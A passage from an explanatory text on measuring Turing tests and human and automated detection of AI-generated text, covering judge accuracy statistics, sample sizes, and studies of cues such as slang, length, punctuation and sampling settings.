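"All verdicts" includes those where the judge said "don't know". The ratio is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equal in number, and negative if the judge is more often wrong. If a judge gives 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 "don't knows", the ratio is 0.30. Tossing a coin in the 30 doubtful cases would give an expected 65 right and 35 wrong, which is also a ratio of 0.30. A judge with a weak but useful hunch in those cases could expect a higher ratio by following it than by saying "don't know". When every verdict is a definite choice between two respondents, the identification ratio equals *pa* in the earlier formula, so it too combines the quality of the imitation with the alertness of the judge.

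Someone testing a chatbot can arrange both conditions. For a chance condition, a second person sits at the machine's terminal and chats through the same software. If judges pick this person noticeably more or less than half the time, something about the terminal, such as a delay in sending messages, may be influencing them. For an identify condition, the tester uses a machine that any attentive person should recognise as one.

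*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* used ELIZA for the identify condition in its three-party games. The 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers who served as judges and human respondents played 1,023 five-minute games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three systems reached a fool rate of at least 50% with suitable instructions. According to UC San Diego, nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, and the models that passed did so in both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute conversations.

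The "persona" in the table is a set of instructions to play a particular human character. The university's release gives the fool rates, and the formula for a choice between two items converts them to *d'* values.

| System | Picked as the human | *d'* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 0.43 |
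| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 1.14 |

If all the judges had clicked at random, they would have picked ELIZA in half of their games. They picked it in 23%, so many of them must have been using what they read in the messages. ELIZA's *d'* is also close to the 1.21 from the two-party test, although a fool rate means something different in each format.

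The ELIZA result is still consistent with a lot of careless judging. If no attentive judge would ever choose ELIZA, every mistake was an unlucky guess. Since guesses are wrong half the time, judges must then have been guessing in 46% of the games. The true share is probably lower, because an attentive judge might mistake ELIZA's evasive replies for those of a bored person.

Even at that upper limit, guessing couldn't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Guesses pull every fool rate towards 50%. If 46% of the GPT-4.5 games were guesses, the judges in the remaining games must have picked the program about 93% of the time. Careless judges therefore made GPT-4.5's result look less extreme than attentive judges would have made it. A rate this far above 50% also means the judges detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Guessing matters more for a system that scores close to 50%, such as LLaMa,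 because inattention alone would produce that result.

The check also doesn't show whether the judges could have caught a subtler imitation. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a critic can always ask for a more demanding baseline than ELIZA. In their two-party test, 36% of judges made small talk and only 13% tried questions about knowledge or reasoning. ELIZA does badly at small talk, so a judge can catch it without asking anything harder. Catching ELIZA is therefore no evidence that the judge would ask questions that a modern language model might fail.

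A check is more informative when it closely resembles the system under test. GPT-4.5 without a persona is a good example, because it differs from the version with one only in its instructions. Judges picked it as the human in 36% of games, so they could often recognise the model's ordinary manner, and the persona changed enough to mislead them. The comparison also shows that a tester evaluates a model together with its instructions. GPT-3.5 fooled judges in 20% of games in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* and in 50% a year later, when it used a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. OpenAI had also updated the model by then.

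Several checks of increasing difficulty can show roughly where the judges begin to fail. In the transcript experiment by Rathi and colleagues, 50 students each read 50 conversations and called real people human 73% of the time. They also read conversations with ELIZA and with GPT-4o under several sets of instructions:

| Imitator | Called human | *d'* |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 12% | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o, told only to persuade the judge that it is human | 30% | 1.14 |
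| GPT-4o, told to be sarcastic and moody | 64% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, told to write informally and make mistakes | 84% | −0.38 |

The students recognised the minimally instructed GPT-4o nearly as well as the Prolific judges had recognised ELIZA, so they could detect more than a program from the 1960s. They had much more trouble with the sarcastic version, and they judged the informal one to be human more often than they did real people. Since all three versions used the same model, a general inability to recognise GPT-4o can't explain the students' failures with the last two.

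A test still needs a known-answer check when its judges are confident, because a confident judge may not be competent. Jones and Bergen argued that their judges weren't guessing at random, partly because those who took GPT-4 for a human reported an average confidence of 73%. In the baseline of the Personal Imitation Game, judges who chose correctly were 86% confident on average, so the ratings carry some information, but those who chose the wrong person still averaged 72%.

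Differences in procedure can make results hard to reconcile. One group of researchers followed Turing's description more closely in a three-party test of GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit and, as a benchmark, ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. All but one of the participants identified the machine. The researchers concluded that it had been premature to claim that language models pass the Turing test, since the earlier experiments had not followed Turing's instructions. Having no time limit gives a judge a real advantage. But the imitator was also different, and GPT-4o without a persona did badly even in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The two sets of results would conflict only if the same model, with the same instructions, passed one test and failed the other.

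### Choosing the human respondents

People sometimes fail to convince a judge that they are human. Warwick and Shah, in *Intelligent Agents*, describe a series of 180 tests at Bletchley Park in 2012, with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five chatbots. Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers, took part as a hidden human and spoke to six judges, none of whom classified him as human. In one conversation he alluded to *The Good Life*, a British television comedy. The judge didn't recognise the reference and decided that he was definitely a machine.

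The instructions may have made such mistakes more likely. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves but not to give away personal details. One of them told a judge "I do not have a name" and claimed not to remember going to school or to work. The judge took this person for a machine, a conclusion Warwick and Shah considered defensible. In Jones and Bergen's two-party test, by contrast, the human respondents were told to persuade the judge that they were human. The Personal Imitation Game went further and paid the target for being recognised.

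An unconvincing human makes any chatbot that plays alongside him look better. Suppose a chatbot fools the judge in 20% of three-party games against four ordinary respondents but in 80% against a fifth, who answers like a machine. If it plays each of them equally often, its overall fool rate is 32%, more than the 30% in Turing's forecast. In a two-party test, the same person lowers the rate at which humans are judged to be human, so the chatbot appears closer to human performance than it would with a better sample of people.

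The Royal Society event spread this risk by rotating the pairings. Each session had five judges, five machines and five hidden humans, and every judge met each machine once, with a different human each time. This gives the machines in a session a similar mix of convincing and unconvincing human partners, which makes their ranking fairer. However, one unconvincing person can still raise the absolute fool rates of all the machines.

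Shared background matters too. The undergraduates in the three-party experiment did slightly better than the Prolific workers, and the UC San Diego researchers suggest this may have been because they could ask each other about shared experiences and campus life. A human student could probably answer a question about a campus café, but a chatbot may not be able to. Judges and human respondents should come from different places if the tester wants to know how well people recognise strangers, and from the same community if the chatbot is meant to pass as a member of it.

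Testers can try out human respondents beforehand in games where both respondents are people. They should settle the instructions and any reasons for excluding people before the main test. Removing people afterwards because judges took them for machines would inflate the rate at which humans are judged human and bias the result against the chatbot. A table listing each human respondent's results lets readers see whether one or two people account for most of the errors.

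### How many judgements are enough

When judges do not score significantly better than chance in a small test, there may simply be too little data. In the Personal Imitation Game, judges chose correctly 13 times out of 20, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.26). They would have needed at least 15 correct choices to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If their true accuracy were 65%, they would reach 15 in only about a quarter of such experiments.

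Jones and Bergen recognised that it is hard to prove there is no effect. They decided in advance to count GPT-4 as passing only if the same analysis found a fool rate below 50% for ELIZA but not for GPT-4. A pass shows that the test could detect a difference as large as ELIZA's, but not that it could detect a small one. GPT-4's fool rate of 54% had a 95% interval from 44% to 63%, so the judges' accuracy with GPT-4 might have been anywhere from 37% to 56%. If the rate for real people stayed at 67%, the *d'* for GPT-4 could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.59.

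Eugene Goostman's result was even less precise. Each machine at the Royal Society played 30 games, so Goostman's 33% means it fooled the judge in 10. The 95% interval is about 19% to 51%. The organisers wanted to know whether a machine could cause more than 30% wrong identifications, and 30 games were far too few to establish that.

To show that judges are close to chance, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest departure from 50% accuracy that wouldn't matter in practice. With a margin of five percentage points, the data must rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and an accuracy of 45% or less, each at the 5% level. The tester can do this by checking that a 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

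If the judges' true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of judgements needed for an 80% chance of success is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 allows a 10% risk of failing at each end of the range, which adds up to the 20% risk overall. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Margin around 50% | Judgements needed | Observed accuracy must lie between |
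|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 215 | 45.6% and 54.4% |
| 5 points | about 860 | 47.8% and 52.2% |
| 2 points | about 5,350 | 49.1% and 50.9% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. The figures are optimistic because they assume that the judges' true accuracy is exactly 50%. If it were 52%, a test with 860 judgements and a five-point margin would succeed only about 54% of the time, even though 52% is well within the margin.

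The same totals apply to a two-party test in which half the respondents are people and half are machines. There, a five-point margin in accuracy corresponds to a ten-point difference between the shares of people and machines that judges call human. The tester would need about 430 judgements of each kind of respondent.

A successful equivalence test shows only that these judges performed close to chance. Ben could pass it by clicking on the left-hand window 860 times. The same judges therefore have to do the known-answer checks, preferably in games that look no different to them from the rest. The checks need far fewer games because the differences to be detected are larger. If the true accuracy against ELIZA is 77%, about 25 games give an 80% chance of showing that the judges as a group are better than chance. Checking an individual judge requires several games with that judge. Someone who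 guesses has a 3% chance of identifying ELIZA correctly five times in a row.

The tester may want to exclude judges who fail the checks. This is fair if the tester sets the rule beforehand and bases it only on the known-answer games, not on how the judge did with the chatbot under test. The fool rate then describes attentive judges. The report should also give the rate for all judges, since people who meet the chatbot outside the experiment may not be paying much attention.

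All these sample sizes assume independent judgements, and several verdicts from one person are not fully independent. A judge who believes that spelling mistakes are a sign of a human may make the same error in every game. If each judge gives *m* verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge is ρ, the effective number of judgements is approximately

total judgements / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

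Rathi and colleagues collected 2,500 judgements from 50 readers. If judgements by the same reader had an illustrative correlation of 0.05, these would provide as much information as about 725 independent ones. The true figure would be lower, because about four people read each transcript and an unusual conversation could mislead all of them. Recruiting many judges to play a few games each gives more information than recruiting a few judges to play many.

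One advantage of repeated games is that they reveal differences between judges. Suppose half the judges know what gives the chatbot away and are right 80% of the time, while the other half misread the same clue and are wrong 80% of the time. Their average accuracy is 50%, and with enough judges the result would pass an equivalence test with any reasonable margin. With one verdict from each judge, nobody could tell this from a test in which everyone guessed. With ten verdicts from each, most of these judges would get about eight or about two right, whereas judges who guessed would mostly get between three and seven right.

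## Finding the differences the judge missed

To find what a judge overlooked in the imitator under test, a tester can measure which features of the material separate genuine items from imitated ones, and then which of those features predict the judge's verdicts. The judge missed a feature if it separates the items but has no influence on the verdicts, and misread it if it influences them in the wrong direction. A known-answer check can't provide this information because it only shows whether the judge can catch some other imitator.

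### Thousands of judges and eight short stories

Zhao and colleagues did this with answers from the Strange Stories test, in which people read short scenes of deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain what a character meant or thought. People and GPT-4 answered questions about eight stories. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that no judge could spot the machine because it had misunderstood the plot. They paired each of 119 GPT-4 answers with a randomly chosen human answer to the same story. They later collected new human answers and paired them with GPT-5 answers, making 120 pairs.

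The judges were 3,824 people recruited through Prolific, 1,904 for GPT-4 and 1,920 for GPT-5. Each read one story with its two answers. Half had to pick the answer written by a human, and half the answer written by an AI. They also rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. Sixteen people judged each pair, four for each combination of instruction and answer order.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
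|---|---|---|
| *d'* of people picking the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| *d'* of people picking the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of a classifier on the same pairs | 98.3% | 92.5% |

These *d'* values are √2 times larger than those from the ASA formula used earlier for a choice between two items, so they are comparable only with each other. A *d'* of 1.10 on this scale means judges are right about 71% of the time, and 0.27 means about 55%. The classifier's 92.5% shows that GPT-5's answers still differed from people's much more than those two figures alone might suggest.

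### What separated the answers and what the judges used

The classifier used twelve features: length, typos, redundancy, detail, punctuation, readability, analytic tone, variety of vocabulary, conversational tone, and references to emotions, to social life and to incorrect facts. Zhao and colleagues chose them by reading the explanations that human and AI judges gave for their decisions. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference on every feature. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights the differences, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the human answer came first.

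GPT-4's answers were longer than people's and had fewer typos and more repetition. By GPT-5, the difference in length had largely disappeared, and the signs of a machine were instead dense punctuation and a lack of typos.

A second set of regressions used the same twelve features to predict the judges' choices. Comparing the two lists of weights shows whether the judges relied on the right features and read them in the right direction. Suppose only typos and length matter, and the classifier gives typos a weight of +4 as a sign of a human and length a weight of −3. A judge whose choices imply weights of +4 and +3 weighs both features in the right proportions but believes that people write longer answers. Zhao and colleagues' "overlap" score ignores the signs, so it would be 1 for this judge. Their "alignment" score includes the signs and would be (16 − 9) / 25, or 0.28. If the judge had misread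 the direction of both features, alignment would be −1.

Alignment fell from 0.70 with GPT-4 to 0.35 with GPT-5 among people asked to pick the human answer, and from 0.78 to 0.62 among those asked to pick the AI answer. With GPT-4, people relied heavily on length and correctly took the longer answer to be the machine's. With GPT-5, they still relied substantially on length, though it was now a weak clue, and they made little use of punctuation and typos.

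Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned to recognise older models and had not updated their habits. One result supports this. Among those who had to pick the AI answer, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did not rely on length in the old way. They correctly used punctuation and typos as clues, and they did better at the task. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and they had no such advantage when they had to pick the human answer.

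### How much of the decline was due to the judges

Human judges did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, partly because the answers became harder to tell apart and partly because the judges made worse use of the differences that remained. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each effect, though Zhao and colleagues don't make one.

On this scale, the *d'* of an unbiased judge is 2Φ⁻¹(proportion correct). The classifier's accuracy of 98.3% corresponds to a *d'* of about 4.24, and 92.5% to about 2.88. If the human judges had kept the same efficiency, which is the ratio of their *d'* to the classifier's, their *d'* would have fallen to 2.88 / 4.24, or 68%, of its earlier value. Any fall beyond that is due to the judges.

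| | Picking the human answer | Picking the AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual *d'* with GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| Expected *d'* with GPT-5 at constant efficiency | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Actual *d'* with GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Fall due to the texts | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Fall due to the judges | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The judges account for 58% of the fall when people had to pick the human answer, and about 25% when they had to pick the AI answer. Even the 25% may be noise, since the expected 0.92 lies within the 95% interval for the actual result (0.54 to 0.99). For the human answer, the expected 0.75 lies well outside the interval (0.07 to 0.48).

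The 4.24 is the least certain number in the calculation, because an accuracy of 98.3% on 119 pairs amounts to two mistakes. With one mistake the classifier's *d'* would have been about 4.8, and with three about 3.9. Those values would put the judges' share of the fall between 47% and 65% for the human answer and between 8% and 39% for the AI answer.

Other evidence against the judges doesn't depend on the classifier. People's *d'* with GPT-5's answers was 0.77 under one instruction and 0.27 under the other. The texts were the same under both, as they were when GPT-4 was the judge, so only the way people approached the task can explain the difference.

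Calling this a failure by the judges may be unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while each person saw one pair and got no feedback. The classifier shows what someone could learn to notice, and a newcomer shouldn't be expected to know all of it. Still, GPT-5 had no labelled pairs and judged far better than people, so the clues could be found without training on this collection. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether they tested the classifier on pairs it had not learned from. If they didn't, the figures are somewhat too high.

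In another respect, the figures may be too low. The twelve features came from judges' explanations, so the classifier could not use clues that no judge had mentioned. A better classifier might find a larger difference in either set of answers and change the attribution.

The scoring method adds a smaller problem. The researchers calculated *d'* separately for each pair, from eight verdicts per instruction, with a correction that prevents infinite values. With this correction, even a perfect judge would score only about 2.56, and scores in the range that people reached fall by roughly a tenth. The conversion of the classifier's accuracy to 4.24 does not include the correction.

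The human answers in the second series also came from different people, so the difference in length could have shrunk partly because of the new writers and not because of GPT-5.

A larger obstacle to applying the results to a Turing test is that the texts were single answers, not conversations, and nobody told the models to pass as human. A prompt that asks for short, careless messages might remove most of the clues that the classifier used, but it might also create new ones.

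### A misleading cue in Finnish

That seems to have happened in the three-party test by Segersven and Henttonen. They recruited participants through Tampere University in May 2026, and 36 people completed the experiment. Each person judged one game while acting as the human respondent in another. The judges had no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. After every question, the judge said which reply they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges did this at least three times before giving a final verdict.

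The imitator was ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had the model write the instructions for its role so that the result would depend less on their skill at writing prompts. The instructions described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone and uses incomplete sentences and everyday expressions. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's reply. They acknowledge that this may have helped the model by removing length as a clue.

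The researchers had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish is less common in training data than English and its spoken form differs markedly from the written one. But 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio (right minus wrong verdicts, divided by all verdicts) was 0.03. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because this ratio did not differ significantly from zero. The 95% interval, calculated from their figures, runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided verdicts count as half right, that means an accuracy between 35% and 68%. The result is compatible with judges who were only guessing and with judges who were right two times out of three.

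The written reasons are more informative. The researchers sorted all 178 rounds of questions and answers by the main basis of the judge's choice.

| Basis of the choice | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
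| Consistency with earlier replies | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Across the other 120 rounds, the ratio was about 0.13. So the near-zero total combines weak but useful judgement in those rounds with the bad habit of relying on language.

Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, giving this reason in 23 rounds. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In the example that Segersven and Henttonen print, a judge asks what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One reply recommends taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other says not to worry so much about what people think. The judge picked the second as human because it was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

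Someone who followed the opposite rule in the 17 rounds with a definite verdict would have been right 15 times. Guessing would produce two or fewer correct answers out of 17 only about once in a thousand tries. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because some judges contributed several rounds and the researchers chose this cue after seeing the data. The result is still good evidence that the machine's replies differed from people's in a way that judges noticed and misinterpreted. ChatGPT had instructions to sound casual, while the human respondents, who were taking part in a university experiment, may have written more formally.

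The judges had some reason to trust the cue. Segersven and Henttonen report that language has consistently been the most accurate basis for catching people who pose as members of a group. An outsider tends to be clumsy with local expressions, but a language model with the right prompt may use them too readily.

### The limits of stated reasons

Segersven and Henttonen each classified all the rounds by the judges' reasons. They disagreed about 69 rounds, or 39%, and settled these by discussion. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the differences between the rows of the table are only approximate. The count of 23 is more reliable because the judges had to mention colloquial or spoken language explicitly.

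A judge's stated reason may also not be the real one. They might choose on a vague impression and look for a justification afterwards. Zhao and colleagues could check this because they had both the explanations and the regressions that predicted the choices. They used GPT-4o to record which of the twelve features each explanation mentioned, after comparing its coding with two human coders' on 379 explanations. For GPT-4's answers, the features people mentioned matched those that predicted their choices fairly well, with an alignment of 0.62 to 0.64. For GPT-5's answers, when people had to pick the AI answer, the two sets overlapped no more than expected by chance.

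Judges' reasons also can't reveal a clue that no judge noticed. The Finnish judges' explanations show that colloquial language misled them, but finding out what else distinguished the replies would require measuring the replies themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did with their story answers.

### Cues that stop working

People misread cues in images as well as in text. Researchers at the Australian National University found that people mistook AI-generated White faces for real ones more often than they recognised photographs of real people. According to ANU's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, the generated faces tended to be better proportioned, and people took this as a sign that they were real. The people who made this mistake most often were also the most confident. The researchers warned that such physical cues would not last long.

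*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* later reported the opposite result, that people judged real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones. It used images from a newer type of generator and faces of several ethnic groups, whereas the earlier work used only White faces. Either change could explain the difference, so a cue that reliably misleads people about one generator's faces may not mislead them about another's.

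Cues that people share as tips can fail too. Many readers treat the em dash as a mark of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in essays by two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained only to continue text used 0.49 per thousand words. The version trained further to follow instructions used none in more than 9,000 words, so a judge looking only for em dashes would have missed it.

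In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told machine text from human text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. The texts differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. But when the researchers described these differences to the models in the prompt, the gap partly closed in more than half of the cases. Publishing a list of cues can therefore make it less useful, and a tester who wants to reuse the list has to measure the cues again for each new model and prompt.

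### Text that fools people but not classifiers

People and classifiers can also notice such different things that a change in the imitator makes it harder for one to detect and easier for the other. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues found this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019).

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule selects one. The simplest rule picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Each unlikely word is rarely chosen, but there are so many that the rule regularly picks one that doesn't fit the text. Top-k sampling prevents this by allowing only the *k* most likely words, here 40. Nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most likely words to reach a fixed share of the total probability, here 96%, so the number of permitted words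 varies from one position to the next.

For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier on 250,000 generated passages and 250,000 passages from the web. Their human judges read passages of up to 192 tokens (words or parts of words). Workers from an online marketplace were right only about half the time. The researchers then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them before they began judging. The table gives the students' accuracy.

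| Rule for choosing words | Students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 words allowed | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| No restriction | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to tell from human text and the easiest for the classifier. By the earlier formula, TV ≥ 1 − 2 × error, its total variation distance from human text was at least 0.28 based on the students' error rate and at least 0.76 based on the classifier's. Someone who tested only with people would have chosen top-k as the best of the three imitations.

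The students noticed errors of meaning, such as a passage that drifted off its topic or one that called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital. Banning unlikely words removes many of these errors but makes common words too frequent. The classifier was good at detecting a slight excess of ordinary words spread over a whole passage, which people are bad at noticing.

The pattern is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The students did slightly better with nucleus text than with unrestricted text, though the restriction should have made their task harder. They also saw only 50 generated passages of each kind.

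*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explained more of the mechanism by counting how often human writers chose a next token that a restricted model could not have produced. This happened about 18% of the time when the model was permitted ten tokens, and about 8% when it was permitted fifty. The missing tokens belonged disproportionately to nouns, verbs and other content words. Simple classifiers that used only the predictability and variety of the wording separated human from machine text almost perfectly under most settings. They did worse as the restrictions became looser, as Ippolito and colleagues had found.

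But Garcés Arias and colleagues found no general trade-off between pleasing people and escaping detection. Across 300 texts, people's quality ratings barely correlated with the classifier's scores for how machine-like the texts were (0.097, not statistically significant). The most detectable method, which searches for the most probable sequence of words, also received the worst ratings. Readers dislike repetitive text, and it is easy for classifiers to detect. However, the raters were judging quality, not guessing who wrote the texts.

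A related conflict arises in the training of modern chatbots. Developers collect people's opinions about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that the answers people prefer to receive need not be the ones they would write. If a model already matched people exactly, this training would aim for

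new probability ∝ human probability × exp(reward / β),

where the reward measures how much people like an answer and β limits how far the model may move. Unless people like every answer equally, the result differs from human behaviour. Say 60% of people answer a question briefly and 40% thoroughly, and the formula triples the relative weight of thorough answers. The model will then answer thoroughly 67% of the time. Every answer is still one that a person might write, but the total variation distance has gone from 0 to 0.27.

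Yuan and colleagues tested this on answers that people had written and voted on online. They trained models on the same answers, weighted either equally or in favour of the popular ones. Models trained with stronger weighting assigned lower probability to new human answers. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning the weights at random had the same effect, so the damage came from uneven weighting rather than from which answers people preferred. Telling a model to play a persona changed its average style but restored less of the variety among different people's answers to the same question.

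This fits the English results in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), where the model closest to human style overall was a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions.

A classifier can pick up a real difference between human and machine text and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the Finnish judges did with slang. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested several detectors on text generated by a small Llama model under 37 settings. One detector, Binoculars, relies on human writing being more surprising than machine writing. Under common settings, it gave a machine text a more machine-like score than a human text in about 99% of comparisons. A slight penalty for repeating words reduced that figure to 7%, and a stronger penalty reduced it to about 2%. The detector's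 scores still separated the two sources almost perfectly, but the machine text had become the more surprising of the two, so it was usually scored as the more human.

Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples from all the settings, and it was at least 95% accurate in each. When they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, its average accuracy fell to 72%. The classifier had learned what one collection of human writing looked like, and was less accurate on people who wrote differently. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a useful standard for human judges only if it has been measured on new texts from the same kinds of people and the same imitator that the judges met.

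## Giving the same imitations to judges of different skill

A tester can also tell a good imitation from a weak judge without measuring any features of the material, by giving the same imitations to better judges. If the fool rate in a three-party test was 50% and falls with the new judges, the earlier judges missed something. If it stays at 50%, the imitation is probably good, and the more skilled the new judges are, the stronger the evidence for that.

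### Two chatbots and two groups of judges

Suppose chatbots A and B each play three-party games against novices and against experts, with these fool rates:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 50% |
| Experts | 50% | 10% |

The two chatbots look equally good in the novices' games, but the experts' games show that B is a poor imitator. By the earlier formula, fool rate = (1 − *pa*) / 2, the experts' *pa* with B is 0.8, so B gives itself away in at least 80% of their games. The novices' *pa* with B is zero, so if B gave itself away as often in their games, they never noticed.

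With A, the experts did no better than the novices. They can't have been careless, because they caught B. But A might have a different weakness that these experts don't know about. For example, an expert who has learned to recognise B's stock phrases may never have noticed that A always agrees with the last thing the judge said. The grid therefore proves that B is flawed but only makes it more likely that A is not.

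With about 25 games in each cell, there is roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 10%. Showing that A's rate with experts is close to 50% requires an equivalence test, which takes hundreds of games, as calculated earlier.

In live conversations, the experts might identify B more often because they ask better questions or because they read the replies better. The tester can find out by having new groups of novices and experts read both sets of transcripts. If experts can't identify B in the novices' transcripts, the novices' questions were too weak to expose it. If novices can't identify B in the experts' transcripts, they don't recognise its slips even when the transcripts contain them.

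### Readers and listeners with more experience

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, came close to this design with finished articles. They hired nine freelancers to judge the same 60 pieces of non-fiction. Thirty came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other thirty from the titles and subtitles of the human articles, at about the same length. Four of the freelancers didn't use chatbots for writing, and five often did.

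| | Four who didn't write with chatbots | Five who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles taken for human | 43% | 7% |
| Human articles taken for human | 48% | 97% |
| *d'* | about 0.1 | about 3.3 |

The first group's accuracy was close to chance, although its average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts. These readers treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. The first group also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true. Both groups read the same articles, so nearly all of the first group's errors were due to the readers.

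Russell and colleagues found their first expert by luck, among five readers of varied backgrounds. This reader edited chatbot text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the expert's, who did about as well on the same articles. The first reader's score may partly reflect picking the best of five. The other four scores are better evidence because the researchers chose those readers for their experience.

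The five experts then judged four more batches of 60 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles in the study, but one of the five did very badly on the last two batches. The table shows how often each kind of AI article passed for human.

| Source of the AI articles | This expert | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 8% |
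| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 7% | 5% |
| o1-Pro | 83% | 5% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to sound human | 100% | 8% |

This reader was one of two experts who made no mistakes on the batch that included articles by Anthropic's Claude. They then accepted almost everything from o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model, as human-written because they trusted signs of informality too much. A tester who had checked this judge only with GPT-4o and Claude would have concluded that o1-Pro was an excellent imitator.

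Experience also mattered with speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, built an online game in which 397 people listened to recorded dialogues and said whether one speaker was a human or a machine. Players who described themselves as most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. If neither group favoured one answer, those figures correspond to a *d'* of about 1.6 and 0.7. Education and gender made little difference. The game had a public leaderboard, so people interested in AI may also have tried harder.

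Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). In most of these tests, the judge saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. In their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, 33 AI experts recognised more of the machines' answers than other judges did, with no significant difference on human answers, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more inclined to answer "machine".

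People tested in a laboratory were only slightly more accurate than online workers on conversations, and about as accurate on image captions and word associations. A tester who wants better judges would probably gain more by recruiting people who know the imitator than by supervising the same kind of people more closely.

### Friends and strangers

For an imitation of one particular person, the relevant expertise is knowing that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five systems to answer as a volunteer would, using an archive of more than 72,000 messages from about ten years of the volunteer's private chats. Some systems learned from the archive by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself until its style is closer to the volunteer's. Others left the model unchanged and looked up relevant old messages when answering each question, and the rest did both.

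The test had 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions. For each question, a judge saw the volunteer's own reply mixed with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges had been friends of the volunteer for at least three years. Five were strangers who received only a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

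The friends ranked the genuine reply first more often than any imitation, and significantly above the best imitation (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred some of the imitations to the genuine reply. They ranked one system, which looked up old messages and had no fine-tuning, significantly above the volunteer (p = 0.00000005). Someone who had asked only strangers might have concluded that this system's replies were more typical of the volunteer than the volunteer's own.

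The friends and the strangers also disagreed about which imitations were good. Systems without fine-tuning did worst with the friends. When asked about city life, the volunteer chose big cities, while the system that the strangers liked said it was drawn to big cities but sometimes wanted a quiet town. A judge who has never met the volunteer could find this balanced answer plausible, but a friend may know that the volunteer would never write it.

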